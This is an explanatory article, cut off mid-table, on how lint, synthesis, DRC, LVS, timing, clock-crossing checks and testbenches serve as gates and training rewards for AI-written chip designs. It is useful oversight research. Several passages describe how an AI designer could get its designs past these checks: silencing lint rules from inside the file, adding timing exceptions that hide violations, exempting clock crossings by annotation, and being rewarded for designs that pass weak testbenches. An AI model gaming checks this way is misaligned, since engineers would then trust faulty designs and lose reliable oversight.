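# Automated Design Checkers as Oversight for AI-Generated Engineering Designs

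## What does a design checker check?

A design checker is software that accepts or rejects an engineering design using fixed rules, tests or proofs. Engineers have used checkers for decades on chips, circuit boards, machine parts and buildings, because fixing a mistake in a file can be much cheaper than fixing it in a finished object. AI systems, chiefly large language models, now produce some of these designs, and developers run the same checkers on them to score the models in training and to choose which designs go forward. The checkers have therefore become a form of AI oversight, and the value of that oversight depends on what each checker examines and what it compares that against.

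Software for designing and checking electronics is called electronic design automation (EDA). Liu, Lu and colleagues report in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* that verification can take over 70% of total design time in many chip projects. Every stage needs its own verification, some of the core problems are computationally intractable, and nobody can patch a fault in finished silicon the way they can patch software. The FDIV bug, an error in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor, reportedly cost Intel around $475 million.

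### A small circuit with a mistake in it

A digital chip starts as a specification, usually in prose. Suppose one sentence of it asks for a circuit that outputs its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Neural networks use this function constantly, under the name ReLU (rectified linear unit). Suppose also that the numbers are signed and 16 bits wide. A designer turns the sentence into RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. The usual language is Verilog, and the core of the circuit fits on one line:

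```verilog
assign out = (in_0 > 16'd0) ? in_0 : 16'd0;
```

In words: if `in_0` is greater than zero, output `in_0`, otherwise output zero. The notation `16'd0` means a zero written in decimal and stored in 16 bits. Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the model k times*, a self-published research proposal, give this line as a failed answer to the ReLU task that Guo and Zhao (2025) set in *ResBench*, a collection of 56 Verilog problems for language models. The line that works differs only in how it writes the zeros:

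```verilog
assign out = (in_0 > 0) ? in_0 : 0;
```

The difference comes from the rule that an expression is unsigned unless all its operands are signed, as UT Austin's *VL2014 EXPRESSION SIZING INTRO* summarises the language standard. A number with a base letter, such as `16'd0`, is unsigned unless the writer adds an "s", as eli (2012) notes in *Signed arithmetics in Verilog*, but a bare `0` is signed. *Arithmetic Overflow Verification using Formal LINT* (Chin, Basaran and Pamarthi, of the chipmaker Renesas) gives examples showing that the rule applies to comparisons as well as sums.

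So the one literal makes the whole comparison unsigned. Chips store a negative number *n* in 16 bits as 65,536 + *n*, so −3 and 65,533 are the same pattern of bits. A signed comparison would read that pattern as −3, which is less than zero, but the unsigned comparison reads it as 65,533, and the circuit passes it through unchanged. Zero and positive inputs also pass through unchanged, as they should, so the faulty ReLU always copies its input and is logically equivalent to sixteen wires. It gives the right answer for 32,768 of the 65,536 possible inputs and the wrong one for every negative number.

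### From code to silicon

The first check is lint, which searches the code for suspicious constructs without running it. Whether lint reports the faulty ReLU depends on the tool. Verilator, an open-source lint and simulation tool, lists no warning for mixing signed and unsigned operands in its manual, *Errors and Warnings*. The nearest warning covers comparisons such as `X < 0`, which can never be true of an unsigned X, and the ReLU's comparison is not of that kind. The Verilog compiler slang has a warning for comparisons between signed and unsigned operands, but its *Warning Reference* does not mark it as on by default. The example there compares two variables, so it is unclear whether a literal would trigger the warning. AMD's Vivado design suite also has a rule against mixing signed and unsigned operands, but AMD's *List of Linter Rules* (2025) limits it to arithmetic operations, which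 may or may not include comparisons.

Lint advice can even lead a writer to make the mistake. Verilator warns when operands have different widths, and its manual suggests, as one fix, writing the constant at the matching width, such as `2'd2`. A writer who does this habitually will put `16'd0` next to a signed 16-bit number. This removes a harmless difference in width, but it also makes the operation unsigned, because `16'd0` is unsigned.

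Simulation runs the design as if it were a program. A testbench feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with expected values. A testbench with only the inputs 0, 5 and 32,767 accepts the faulty ReLU. Adding the input −3, with an expected output of 0, makes the test fail because the circuit returns −3. Any other negative input would also expose the fault, so ten random inputs would miss it only about once in a thousand runs. Most faults are harder to find. A fault that affects only one of 65,536 possible inputs would escape nearly every test of ten random inputs. Even a negative input won't expose the ReLU fault if the expected values were computed with the same faulty expression.

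Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It also acts as a checker because it fails on code that doesn't describe a buildable circuit. The faulty ReLU is legal Verilog, so it passes synthesis with at most a warning that a signed value has become unsigned.

Equivalence checking proves that two designs give the same outputs for all allowed inputs. In the chip flow, it normally compares the RTL with the gate-level netlist, as the open-source design guide ocdcpro describes, so it catches errors that synthesis introduced. The faulty ReLU passes this check because its gates copy the input, just as its code does. If an engineer instead compares the code with a correct ReLU, the same kind of tool finds the difference and can return an input for which the outputs differ.

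The netlist then becomes a layout, the set of shapes from which a factory makes its photographic masks. LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial*, the introduction to an open-source system that chains these tools together, lists the main steps. Floorplanning divides the chip's area, placement gives each gate a position, clock-tree synthesis builds the branching wires that carry the clock signal, and routing draws the remaining connections in metal. Signoff, the last stage before manufacture, consists mainly of three checks.

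Static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path through the circuit and compares the earliest and latest arrival of each signal with the time the clock allows. The tutorial's example is a 32-bit multiplier with a clock period of 25 nanoseconds. The tool analyses it at nine combinations of manufacturing variation, wiring, voltage and temperature, from −40 to 100 °C. It finds no violation, and the slowest path has more than 16 nanoseconds to spare. This result does not show that the multiplier computes the right product, because timing analysis, according to the tutorial, "tells nothing about the correctness of that function".

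A design rule check (DRC) compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's limits, such as the minimum distance between two pieces of metal on the same layer. LibreLane runs two DRC programs, Magic and KLayout, because each catches errors the other misses. Layout versus schematic (LVS) derives a netlist from the shapes and compares it with the netlist the layout should contain. It finds wires that wrongly touch, missing connections, and missing components. A layout of the faulty ReLU can pass all three checks, and there is no reason its mistake would make any of them harder to pass.

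LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables* lists switches that, by default, turn on lint, timing analysis, DRC and LVS and leave equivalence checking off. It has no switch for simulation. The tutorial lists functional verification as the designer's task, to be done once on the RTL and again on the netlist. A designer who skips it can still finish the flow with a manufacturable layout and clean reports.

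### From schematic to copper

A circuit board starts as a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between their pins. Each connection is called a net, and the complete set of nets is the netlist. The designer then arranges the components on the board and draws the nets as copper traces. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard checks. An electrical rule check (ERC) examines the schematic for connection faults such as floating pins and shorted nets. A design rule check (DRC) examines the physical board for trace widths, clearances and drill sizes. An error that gets past both checks and human review means a new manufacturing run, which usually costs tens of thousands of dollars and can delay the project by a few weeks to several months.

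Board designs can contain errors comparable to the faulty ReLU. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, an ERC checks that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not whether it is connected to the reset circuit that the manufacturer's datasheet specifies. A board carrying a chip with the ReLU fault can also pass ERC, because the rules apply to the chip's pins and not to its logic.

### Three questions

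Each of these checkers checks whether a design is well formed, whether it matches another description of the same design, or whether it does what somebody wanted.

Lint, synthesis, DRC, ERC and timing analysis check a design's form. Their rules come from the language, the factory or the physics of the circuit, so the same rules apply to a multiplier and a ReLU. Timing analysis is a slight exception because the designer has to supply the clock period, which specifies the circuit's intended speed but not its intended function.

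Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checking and equivalence checking between RTL and netlist both test whether two representations of a design match. They catch errors introduced when the design is converted from one representation to the next, but they don't catch a mistake that was already in the original and was carried over correctly.

To check whether a design does what somebody wanted, a checker needs a statement of what they wanted. In simulation, this is the list of expected outputs. In equivalence checking, it is a reference design that the engineers take as correct, and in other proof methods it is a set of written properties. Sometimes the same tool is used to check whether two descriptions match, and the only difference here is that the second description is treated as the statement of what was wanted. Somebody must write that description, and it can be incomplete or wrong. The ReLU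 file cannot supply it, because the code records what the circuit does with a negative number, not what it should do.

| Checker | What it compares | Question | Verdict on the faulty ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint | Code with a list of suspicious constructs | Form | Depends on tool and settings |
| Synthesis | Code with what gates can implement | Form | Accepts |
| Timing analysis | Signal delays with the clock period | Form | Accepts |
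| DRC | Shapes with manufacturing limits | Form | Accepts |
| ERC | Board connections with electrical rules | Form | Accepts |
| LVS | Layout with netlist | Match | Accepts |
| Equivalence checking | RTL with its own netlist | Match | Accepts |
| Equivalence checking | RTL with a correct reference design | Intent | Rejects |
| Simulation | Outputs with expected values | Intent | Rejects if the testbench includes a negative input and expects 0 |

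### False accepts and false alarms

A false accept is a wrong design that a checker passes, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong designs that it passes. By this definition, DRC falsely accepts the faulty ReLU even though DRC works correctly. The problem arises when someone treats the clean report as evidence about the circuit's function.

In the published ResBench results, nine language models wrote 675 designs for the benchmark's machine-learning category, which contains the ReLU task and four others. Of these, 514 passed their testbenches, 74 failed synthesis, and 87 passed synthesis but computed the wrong thing. If the testbench verdicts are correct, 161 designs were wrong and synthesis accepted 87 of them, a false-accept rate of 54%. An engineer is more likely to want to know how many of the accepted designs are wrong. Synthesis accepted 601 designs, so the 87 wrong ones make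 up about 14%. This figure can be very different from the false-accept rate because it also depends on how many of the designs were right to begin with. If nearly all of them were, few of the designs that even a weak checker accepts will be wrong. Testbenches also accept some wrong designs, and measuring how many requires a stronger check.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a checker rejects a correct design. Chin and colleagues give the example of adding two 4-bit numbers. The sum can reach 30, which needs five bits, so ordinary lint reports an overflow whenever a designer stores it in four. But in their example, earlier logic limits each number to 7, so the sum never exceeds 14 and four bits are enough. (They call such reports "false negatives", though most writers would call them false positives.) Separating false alarms from real faults by hand is slow and error-prone.

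False alarms also weaken a checker, because people who get too many of them turn rules off. Verilator accepts a comment inside the design file that silences a chosen rule for the lines that follow. The design's author, human or AI, can therefore disable part of the check from within the file being checked.

### When the designer is an AI system

Design rules are based on past mistakes, and until recently humans made nearly all of those mistakes. Dumont and colleagues argue that ERC, DRC and simulation "only catch issues that the engineer has already anticipated". They sell an AI review tool meant to fill this gap, so they have an interest in the claim, but it does follow from how the rules are developed. If an AI system makes mistakes that engineers have not met before, there may be no rule to catch them. There is some evidence that AI systems make an unusual mix of errors. In the pipelining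 category of ResBench, GPT-3.5 produced 75 designs, of which 59 passed synthesis and none worked. Guo and Zhao conclude that the models handle basic syntax but often fail on complex functional logic, and checks of form are poorly suited to catching such failures. Those models are now several generations old, and the benchmark has no human designers for comparison.

The ReLU mistake, on the other hand, is one that human engineers have long made. Signed arithmetic has its own entry in Sutherland HDL's *Standard Gotchas*, a catalogue of traps in Verilog, and the Renesas engineers wrote their guidelines because not all designers know the sign rules well. So AI and human errors may differ more in their circumstances than in kind. An engineer who writes a ReLU usually knows that it is meant to remove negative numbers, and would probably test a negative input early. A model can also submit many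 versions of a design where an engineer submits one, which makes a rare false accept more likely to occur.

A checker's mistakes matter more when it is used as a review gate or a training reward. A review gate is a point in a design process that a design may pass only if set checks or reviewers accept it. LibreLane's *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables* describes simple automatic gates. By default, the flow stops immediately on a lint error, and a mismatch in LVS raises an error at the end. A checker reward is a training score computed from a checker's output, such as the tests a design passes, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. If the testbench contains no negative input, the faulty ReLU passes the gate and earns the reward, and the model becomes more likely to write `16'd0` again. A score that also favours small circuits makes this worse,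 because the faulty ReLU is only sixteen wires and needs no lookup tables, the small memories from which a reconfigurable chip builds its logic. In ResBench, the smallest passing ReLU from each model used 8 or 16 of them. Guo and Zhao assign an infinite size to any design that fails its tests, but this only helps if the tests catch the fault.

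## What do rule checks on code, layout and timing catch and miss?

Engineers can run lint, synthesis, DRC, LVS and timing analysis on an AI-written design as soon as it exists, without anyone stating what the chip is for. This makes them the easiest checks to use as an acceptance gate or a training reward. Their value depends on how many of the AI systems' mistakes break a rule.

### Rules for code

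Some chip code is wrong whatever its purpose. Take a block that is supposed to contain only gates and no memory:

```verilog
always @(*)
  if (enable) y = a;
```

This gives `y` a value only when `enable` is 1. When `enable` is 0, Verilog keeps the old value, so synthesis has to add a latch, a small memory cell that the designer probably didn't want. Lint finds the problem by checking that every branch assigns every output, regardless of what `y` means. Similarly, it can flag two parts of the code that drive the same wire, because they will conflict whenever one outputs 1 and the other 0. *Qihe* (2026) describes a framework that analyses Verilog without running it and also checks for registers that lack a proper reset. An accumulator without a reset starts from an arbitrary value, so every later sum is off by that amount.

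Rule checks can also find faults that simulation misses. If a designer writes `always @(a) y = a & b;`, the simulator recomputes `y` only when `a` changes, but the synthesized AND gate also responds to `b`. A testbench that changes `a` every time it changes `b` never shows the difference. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) points out that a design can pass every simulation input and still carry defects of this sort into synthesis. Its system, VeriRefine, checks a structured description of the circuit against such rules and writes Verilog only after the errors are gone.

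### How often AI-written code breaks them

*Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on 202 Verilog tasks, with five attempts per task, for 32,320 attempts in all. Each design had to pass three checks in order: parsing by the simulator Icarus Verilog, synthesis by the open-source tool Yosys into the cells of a 45-nanometre library, and a testbench.

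Only 195 designs, or 0.6% of the attempts, parsed and then failed synthesis. The study gives no such counts for the other two gates, parsing and correct function, but the results for GPT-5.4-Pro indicate that most failures occurred there. Only three of that model's 1,010 attempts failed synthesis. It also left about 38 tasks unsolved after five tries each, so at least 190 of its designs failed, and nearly all of these must have failed to parse or computed the wrong thing.

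The causes of the 195 synthesis failures differ between open-weight and proprietary models. Among the open-weight models' failures, 40% came from references to modules that don't exist, 29% from constructs that work in simulation but have no equivalent in gates, and 13% from simulation commands such as `$display` left inside the design. Proprietary models rarely made these mistakes. Of their failures, 46% were code that Icarus accepted and Yosys rejected as a syntax error, and another 12% were designs that Yosys could not finish synthesizing within 30 seconds. Some of these may be false alarms, since another synthesis tool might accept the code and a slow synthesis run doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. One weak model, Mistral-Nemo, accounted for 57 of the 195 failures.

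Synthesis also shows how large and how slow a circuit is, and Fu and colleagues turn this into a score. They divide the design's area and delay by those of an expert's design, average the two ratios, and add 0.1 for each synthesis warning beyond the expert's own. The score is 100 divided by the result, with a ceiling of 100. A correct circuit with one and a half times the expert's area, equal delay and no extra warnings has a cost of 1.25 and scores 80. GPT-4.1 solved 76.7% of the tasks but scored only 62.8 overall. (The overall score gives harder tasks more weight, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

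*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is the better source for the share of designs lost at each stage. The researchers ran 17 models ten times on each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval, a standard benchmark, and sorted the failures into four levels. A *syntactic* error, such as a block with no `end`, makes the parser reject the code. Code with a *semantic* error parses but breaks a fixed rule, such as one on latches or multiple drivers. Code with a *functional* error obeys all the rules but fails the testbench. A functional error is *solvable* if the same model passes the problem in at least one of its ten tries, and *unsolvable* otherwise.

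Their example of a solvable error is a counter that should run from 0 to 9 and start again:

```verilog
if (rst) cnt <= 0;
else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;
else cnt <= cnt + 1;
```

The counter resets to 0 only after reaching 10, so it takes eleven values instead of ten. No general rule could flag this as an error, because an eleven-value counter is a valid circuit that some designs might need.

The table gives their results for six models, with the two functional levels added together. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong designs that pass both parsing and the fixed rules. This rate assumes the testbench verdicts are right.

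| Model | Syntactic (%) | Semantic (%) | Functional (%) | Pass (%) | False-accept rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 90.8 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 81.7 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 67 |
| ScaleRTL-32B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 75.0 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 64.4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.4 | 6.5 | 24.1 | 11.9 | 27 |

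Semantic errors have become rare in most strong models. Six of the nine proprietary models made them in 0.6% of attempts or fewer. Syntax errors are less predictable. Gemini 3 Pro's code failed to parse in 29% of attempts in this study, yet the model came first in the ranking by Fu and colleagues, so part of that figure may come from how each study prompted the model and extracted its code. All these models date from early 2026 or before and wrote their code without access to a compiler. An agent that can run the compiler will fix many syntax and semantic errors before anyone else sees the design.

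Training also shifts errors toward the kind that rule checks miss. Liu and colleagues trained a general reasoning model, K2-Think-SFT, by reinforcement learning, with a reward based almost entirely on passing testbenches. Syntactic and semantic errors fell from 22.3% to 11.6% of attempts, while functional errors rose from 13.1% to 16.6%. The pass rate also rose, from 64.5% to 71.8%, and the share of rule-abiding designs that were wrong hardly moved (17% before, 19% after), so the paper's conclusion that such training merely teaches models to compile seems too strong. But the false-accept rate, the share of wrong designs that the rules accept, went from 37% to 59%, although the rules had not changed. On 13 of the problems, the model went from usually passing the testbench to never passing it, and a rule check would not reveal this.

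### The errors that remain

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, read 306 faulty designs from five models and sorted them by cause. Weak knowledge of Verilog caused 41 of the failures, and misreading the specification caused most of the rest. The most common Verilog mistake was assigning a value to a plain wire inside a procedural block, which breaks a fixed rule. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made it nine times, GPT-3.5 Turbo eight times, GPT-4 Turbo once, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the newest of the five, never. DeepSeek had only 17 faulty designs in total, 2 of them from weak knowledge of Verilog.

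Even some of the Verilog mistakes are legal code. One model, asked to count the ones in a two-bit value, used the value itself. This works for 00 and 01, but gives 2 instead of 1 for 10, and 3 instead of 2 for 11. The misread specifications are even harder for a rule to catch. They include edge detectors that lose the previous input on reset and state machines with a missing transition. In the NVIDIA results, Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at arithmetic problems but only 71.7% of attempts at sequential logic, where the output depends on earlier clock cycles.

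Some of the remaining failures may not be the models' fault. All 17 models failed the same six VerilogEval problems, one of which requires only eight flip-flops, the simplest kind of register. A model that can build a branch predictor can presumably build that, so the problem or its reference design may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found cases where the reference design sets initial values that the description never mentions, and one where the description first specifies any change in the input and then only changes from 0 to 1.

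### How a design rule check measures shapes

A chip layout is a stack of layers, each made of polygons. A DRC rule is a line in a script that measures them. The rule file that FOSS EDA Tools hosts for an open 130-nanometre process contains this measurement:

```ruby
hvtp.width(0.38, euclidian)
```

One line in a layout rule script finds every place where a shape on the layer `hvtp`, which marks where the factory adjusts certain p-type transistors, is narrower than 0.38 micrometres. *DRC runsets*, part of the manual for the open-source layout tool KLayout, explains how such a line works. By default, KLayout first merges shapes that touch. It then compares edges. The distance between two edges is a width if the inside of a shape lies between them, and a spacing if empty space does. Wherever the distance is below the limit, KLayout marks the offending parts of both edges as a pair to show the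 engineer where to look.

Suppose two rectangles on this layer, each 0.30 micrometres wide, sit side by side. If they touch, KLayout treats them as one shape 0.60 micrometres wide, and it passes. Moving one of them 0.10 micrometres away produces three violations, because both rectangles are now too narrow and the gap between them is below the file's 0.38 micrometre minimum. Other rules compare layers. The `hvtp` shape has to extend at least 0.18 micrometres beyond the gate of each p-type transistor it covers, and the script finds those gates by intersecting the layers that form them. DRC therefore locates transistors, but its calculations don't depend on what the transistors are for.

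Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, a reference site on chip manufacture, gives examples of errors that a design rule check (DRC) misses. A missing contact, two swapped terminals or an accidental extra transistor breaks no design rule, so the layout is still "DRC clean" even though it no longer contains the right circuit.

### How LVS recovers a circuit from shapes

LVS is meant to find such faults. KLayout's *LVS Introduction* goes through the steps for an inverter, a two-transistor circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The script first extracts the transistors, which form wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses a doped region. The crossing is the gate, and the doped areas on either side are the source and drain. The script then lists which layers connect to which, for instance polysilicon to contacts and contacts to the first metal layer. KLayout follows the touching shapes to determine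 which terminals share a net, and this produces a netlist. It simplifies the netlist, reads the schematic's netlist from a file, and tries to pair all the devices and nets in the two so that every terminal connects to the matching net.

Synopsys, a large maker of chip-design software, calls a layout-versus-schematic (LVS) comparison clean if all the devices and nets match. Engineers can also choose to compare device properties, such as dimensions. If they don't, LVS can accept a transistor drawn at half its intended width, and the design rule check (DRC) will accept it too as long as it is above the minimum width.

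KLayout's *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview* states that if the two netlists are equivalent, "the circuit is likely to work in the intended fashion". That is true only if the schematic is right. Suppose a chip needs an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the designer draws a standard four-transistor NAND gate, leaving out the two-transistor inverter that would make it an AND. The layout engineer then lays out the NAND as drawn. DRC passes because the shapes are wide enough and far enough apart, and LVS passes because the four transistors are connected as in the schematic, even though the gate's output is wrong for every input.

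If the layout engineer had noticed the mistake and drawn an AND gate, LVS would have rejected the layout, because it would contain two transistors that the schematic doesn't have.

### An AI-made layout that worked in silicon

Most small chips have a ring of pads around the edge, where the maker attaches wires for signals and power. On chips that mix analogue and digital circuits, engineers still assemble this ring largely by hand. *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* describes an AI agent that does this job. A language model turns the engineer's list of pins into a structured description called an intent graph, which gives each pad a device type, a position and connections. Ordinary Python code then calculates the coordinates and writes the scripts that draw the schematic and the layout. Commercial software runs DRC and LVS on the result.

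The agent was tested on 30 cases adapted from ten real chip projects. With either Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, 28 of the 30 layouts passed DRC and 23 passed both DRC and LVS. With GPT-4o, 19 passed both, and GPT-4o without the agent passed none. All three versions of the agent solved the ten simple cases but only two to four of the ten hard ones. A run took about four or five minutes, compared with roughly eight hours for a human designer.

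The figures also show that DRC and LVS each catch errors the other misses. In the Claude and DeepSeek runs, five of the 28 layouts that passed DRC had circuits that didn't match the schematic. In another test, the researchers removed the intent graph and let the model write its own Python. A vision-language model judged all the rings to have the right shape, and 20% passed DRC, but none passed LVS.

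LVS is weaker evidence here than in a flow where a human draws the schematic, because the agent produces both the schematic and the layout. If the language model had put a power pin in the wrong domain, the mistake would have passed from the intent graph into both, and LVS would have found a match. The check that compares the intent graph with the engineer's request guards against this. Zhang and colleagues report that all 30 graphs were correct, so the failures in this test came later, in the drawing.

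They also had a chip made with one of these rings. It was 1 millimetre square, with 48 pads, in a 28-nanometre process. Two human designers drew the core and the agent drew the ring. When the team changed the order of the pins late in the project, the agent redrew the ring in minutes. The finished layout passed DRC and LVS, and measurements confirmed that the fabricated chip worked.

This is good evidence that an AI-made layout with clean reports can work, but it is only one chip. A pad ring is also a favourable case, because it has a regular structure, the team had written down its conventions for the agent, and the human reviewers knew what to expect. Estimating how often clean AI-made layouts fail would require a count of failures as well as successes. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chip-design agents, cites a more ambitious example, in which an agent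 called Design Conductor produced a processor layout from a short specification and met its timing targets. However, it describes only the layout and gives no measurements from a manufactured chip.

### The arithmetic of timing

Most digital circuits consist of registers, which store values, with logic between them. At each tick of the clock, a register releases a new value, the logic processes it, and the next register stores the result at the following tick. The result has to arrive slightly early, because a register needs its input to hold still for a short time before the tick, called the setup time. If the tick reaches both registers at the same moment, the condition is:

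**clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time**

Suppose the clock period is 2.00 nanoseconds, the first register takes 0.15 to release its value, the logic takes 1.60, and the setup time is 0.10. The total is 1.85, so the path has 0.15 nanoseconds to spare, which engineers call slack. If a longer chain of gates raises the logic delay to 1.95, the total is 2.20 and the slack is −0.20. The second register may then store a value before the logic has finished. A slower clock fixes this, but it can't fix a hold violation, in which a new value arrives too soon through short logic and replaces the old one before the next register has safely stored it.

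A timing tool does this sum for every path and reports the worst result. Zhou and colleagues ran three existing designs through an automated layout flow. None had DRC violations in its routing, so a DRC check alone would have passed all three, but two missed their timing targets. A circuit of only 751 cells missed by 1.46 nanoseconds, and one with 492,693 cells missed by 0.04 nanoseconds. The third, a small processor with 27,590 cells, had 5.44 nanoseconds to spare on a 12-nanosecond clock.

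A timing check compares the delay of each path with a limit based on the clock period, which an engineer or, increasingly, an AI agent writes into a constraints file. If a chip has two clocks and the file mentions only one, the tool has no limit for the other clock's paths and leaves them unchecked. The list of violations can then be empty even if half the chip is too slow. Tools can list the unchecked paths separately, but someone has to request that list and read it.

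The file can also contain exceptions. Some paths have more than one clock cycle to finish because the receiving register waits, and the engineer declares this with a line such as:

```tcl
set_multicycle_path 2 -setup -from [get_cells a_reg] -to [get_cells b_reg]
```

Suppose the path from `a_reg` to `b_reg` needs 3.40 nanoseconds. If the tool allows one clock period of 2.00 nanoseconds, the path fails by 1.40. With the exception, the tool allows two periods, or 4.00 nanoseconds, and reports 0.60 to spare. That is correct if `b_reg` waits two cycles before storing a value. If it stores a value every cycle, the chip will compute with unfinished results, but the timing report will still show 0.60 to spare. A *false path* exception removes the path from the analysis because the engineer has declared that its timing never matters.

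An agent with permission to edit this file can therefore make a violation disappear without changing any gates. It may do so by mistake, because an incorrect exception has the same form as a correct one. CLOSER-Bench includes an audit of unconstrained paths for this reason.

### Signals that cross between clocks

Many chips have several clocks that run independently. When a signal passes from a register on one clock to a register on another, the setup condition can't hold every time, because the clocks drift relative to each other and the signal will eventually change just as the second register stores it. The register can then hover between 0 and 1 for a while before it settles, a condition called metastability. Since no fixed period applies to such a path, engineers usually exempt it from timing analysis. Functional simulation doesn't show the problem either, because it normally treats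 registers as ideal.

A clock-domain crossing check covers this gap by examining the circuit's structure. It identifies the clock that drives each register, finds every path whose two ends have different clocks, and checks that the receiving end has a synchroniser. The synchroniser is usually two registers in a row, which gives a value hovering between 0 and 1 an extra cycle to settle. The check needs a correct list of clocks but no description of the chip's function.

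A clock-crossing check that considers each wire separately can accept a broken design. Suppose a four-bit counter crosses to another clock, with a proper synchroniser on each wire. When the counter goes from 7 to 8, all four bits change at once, from 0111 to 1000. The synchronisers may pass on the changes in different cycles, so the receiver can briefly read 1111 (15) or 0000 (0). The check finds nothing wrong because each wire is properly synchronised. More thorough tools have rules for groups of signals, but they must infer the groups or have the user specify them.

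*Arch* (2026) presents a hardware language designed for AI systems to write, with such checks built into the compiler. The compiler already tracks clock domains. A planned extension will do the same for reset signals and report an error wherever a crossing has neither a synchroniser nor a note from the designer declaring it safe. The note is convenient for human engineers with good reasons to use it, but it also lets an AI designer exempt a crossing from the check, as a timing exception would. For now, the compiler accepts labels for reset domains without enforcing them, so code can carry these labels without its reset crossings having been checked.

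### What a clean report is worth

Catching a mistake with these checks takes far less time and money than fabricating a faulty chip. According to Zhou and colleagues, synthesis and timing analysis take minutes and a full layout run takes tens of minutes, while Zhang and colleagues put fabrication at about three months and over $10,000 per square millimetre. The same files and settings should also give the same result each time, and a designer can't change that result by arguing. A human or AI reviewer might accept a persuasive explanation of why a gap of 0.10 micrometres is fine, but DRC measures the gap and rejects it.

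Lint warnings are more open to dispute than design rule check (DRC) violations. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a team that ran a commercial lint tool over chip designs to look for security holes. Most warnings were not vulnerabilities by themselves. The team had to read each one in context, prioritize those near keys and access controls, and confirm the real ones by inspecting the code and, where possible, by simulation or proof. Lint covered many modules quickly, but it could not show whether an attacker could exploit what it found.

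The harder limit is that passing these checks adds little evidence that a good model's design works. In the NVIDIA results, 12% of all designs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were right, compared with 33% of those that parsed and broke no fixed rule. For GPT-5.4, the share rose only from 82% to 83%. Violations are still useful for any model, because they usually point to a specific fault that someone can fix in minutes. But better models now make few of the mistakes these rules can find, and an engineer who wants to know whether their circuits work has to compare them with a specification.

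## How many chip designs that pass their tests are still wrong?

Engineers usually check a chip design against its specification by running a testbench in simulation, but AI-written designs that pass can still be wrong. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) examined 448 designs that had passed an NVIDIA benchmark's tests and found that at least 31, or about 7%, were faulty. Among the designs they could compare with a reference, 13% were faulty.

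Simulation misses faults because it tries only a sample of the possible inputs. A 32-bit adder has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs per second would need 585 years to finish. Memory makes the problem worse because the output then depends on earlier inputs too. A circuit with one 8-bit input has only 256 possible inputs in a single clock cycle, but about 10^48 possible input sequences over 20 cycles.

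A testbench therefore tries some values an engineer chose, such as zero and the largest allowed number, and often some random ones. A starting number called a seed determines the whole random sequence, so rerunning the test with the same seed repeats the same inputs.

### What coverage measures

Engineers use code coverage to see how much of a design their tests have exercised. During a run, the simulator records which lines ran, which branches the design took and which signals changed between 0 and 1. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't find a fault in a line that never ran. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the design is correct, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the testbench checked the results. If someone deletes every expected value from a testbench, the coverage stays the same, but the testbench can no longer fail a design.

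Passing a test can mean little for designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that manufactures many small community designs together. In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) removed one module at a time from these projects and asked language models to recreate it from the surrounding code. Code that compiled passed the project's own testbench 95–97% of the time. By contrast, more than half of the code that compiled failed on CVDP, the NVIDIA benchmark that Wang and colleagues later audited.

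The Tiny Tapeout testbenches turned out to check very little. In the median project, the tests reached about 67% coverage and contained a single assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if a condition is false. Only about 26% of the testbenches had more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage. (Counting assertions is a crude measure, since one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of outputs.)

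Ghorab and colleagues then used a proof tool to compare each new module with the one it replaced. Qwen3-Coder, the model with the most matches, wrote code that compiled in 86.8% of tasks, but the tool proved it equivalent to the original in only 23.4%. If 95% of this model's compiling modules also passed their tests, then about 70% of the passing modules had no proof of equivalence. Some of those may still be right, because the models had no specification and may have written a different module that would serve the project just as well, and because the tool can fail to prove a match that exists. But a developer who trained a model to pass these testbenches would be rewarding little more than code that compiles.

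### Mutation testing on a small circuit

Mutation testing measures how well a testbench detects faults. An engineer starts with a design that passes, inserts one small fault to create a mutant, and runs the testbench again. After repeating this with many different faults, the engineer calculates the mutation score, the share of mutants that the testbench rejects.

Take a circuit that limits a 4-bit unsigned number to at most 9:

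```verilog
assign y = (a > 4'd9) ? 4'd9 : a;
```

Suppose the testbench tries 3, expecting 3, and 12, expecting 9. These two inputs exercise both branches, so line and branch coverage are complete. Five mutants give the following results:

| Change to the circuit | Output for 3 | Output for 12 | Testbench verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 3 | 9 | Accepts |
| `>` becomes `<` | 9 | 12 | Rejects |
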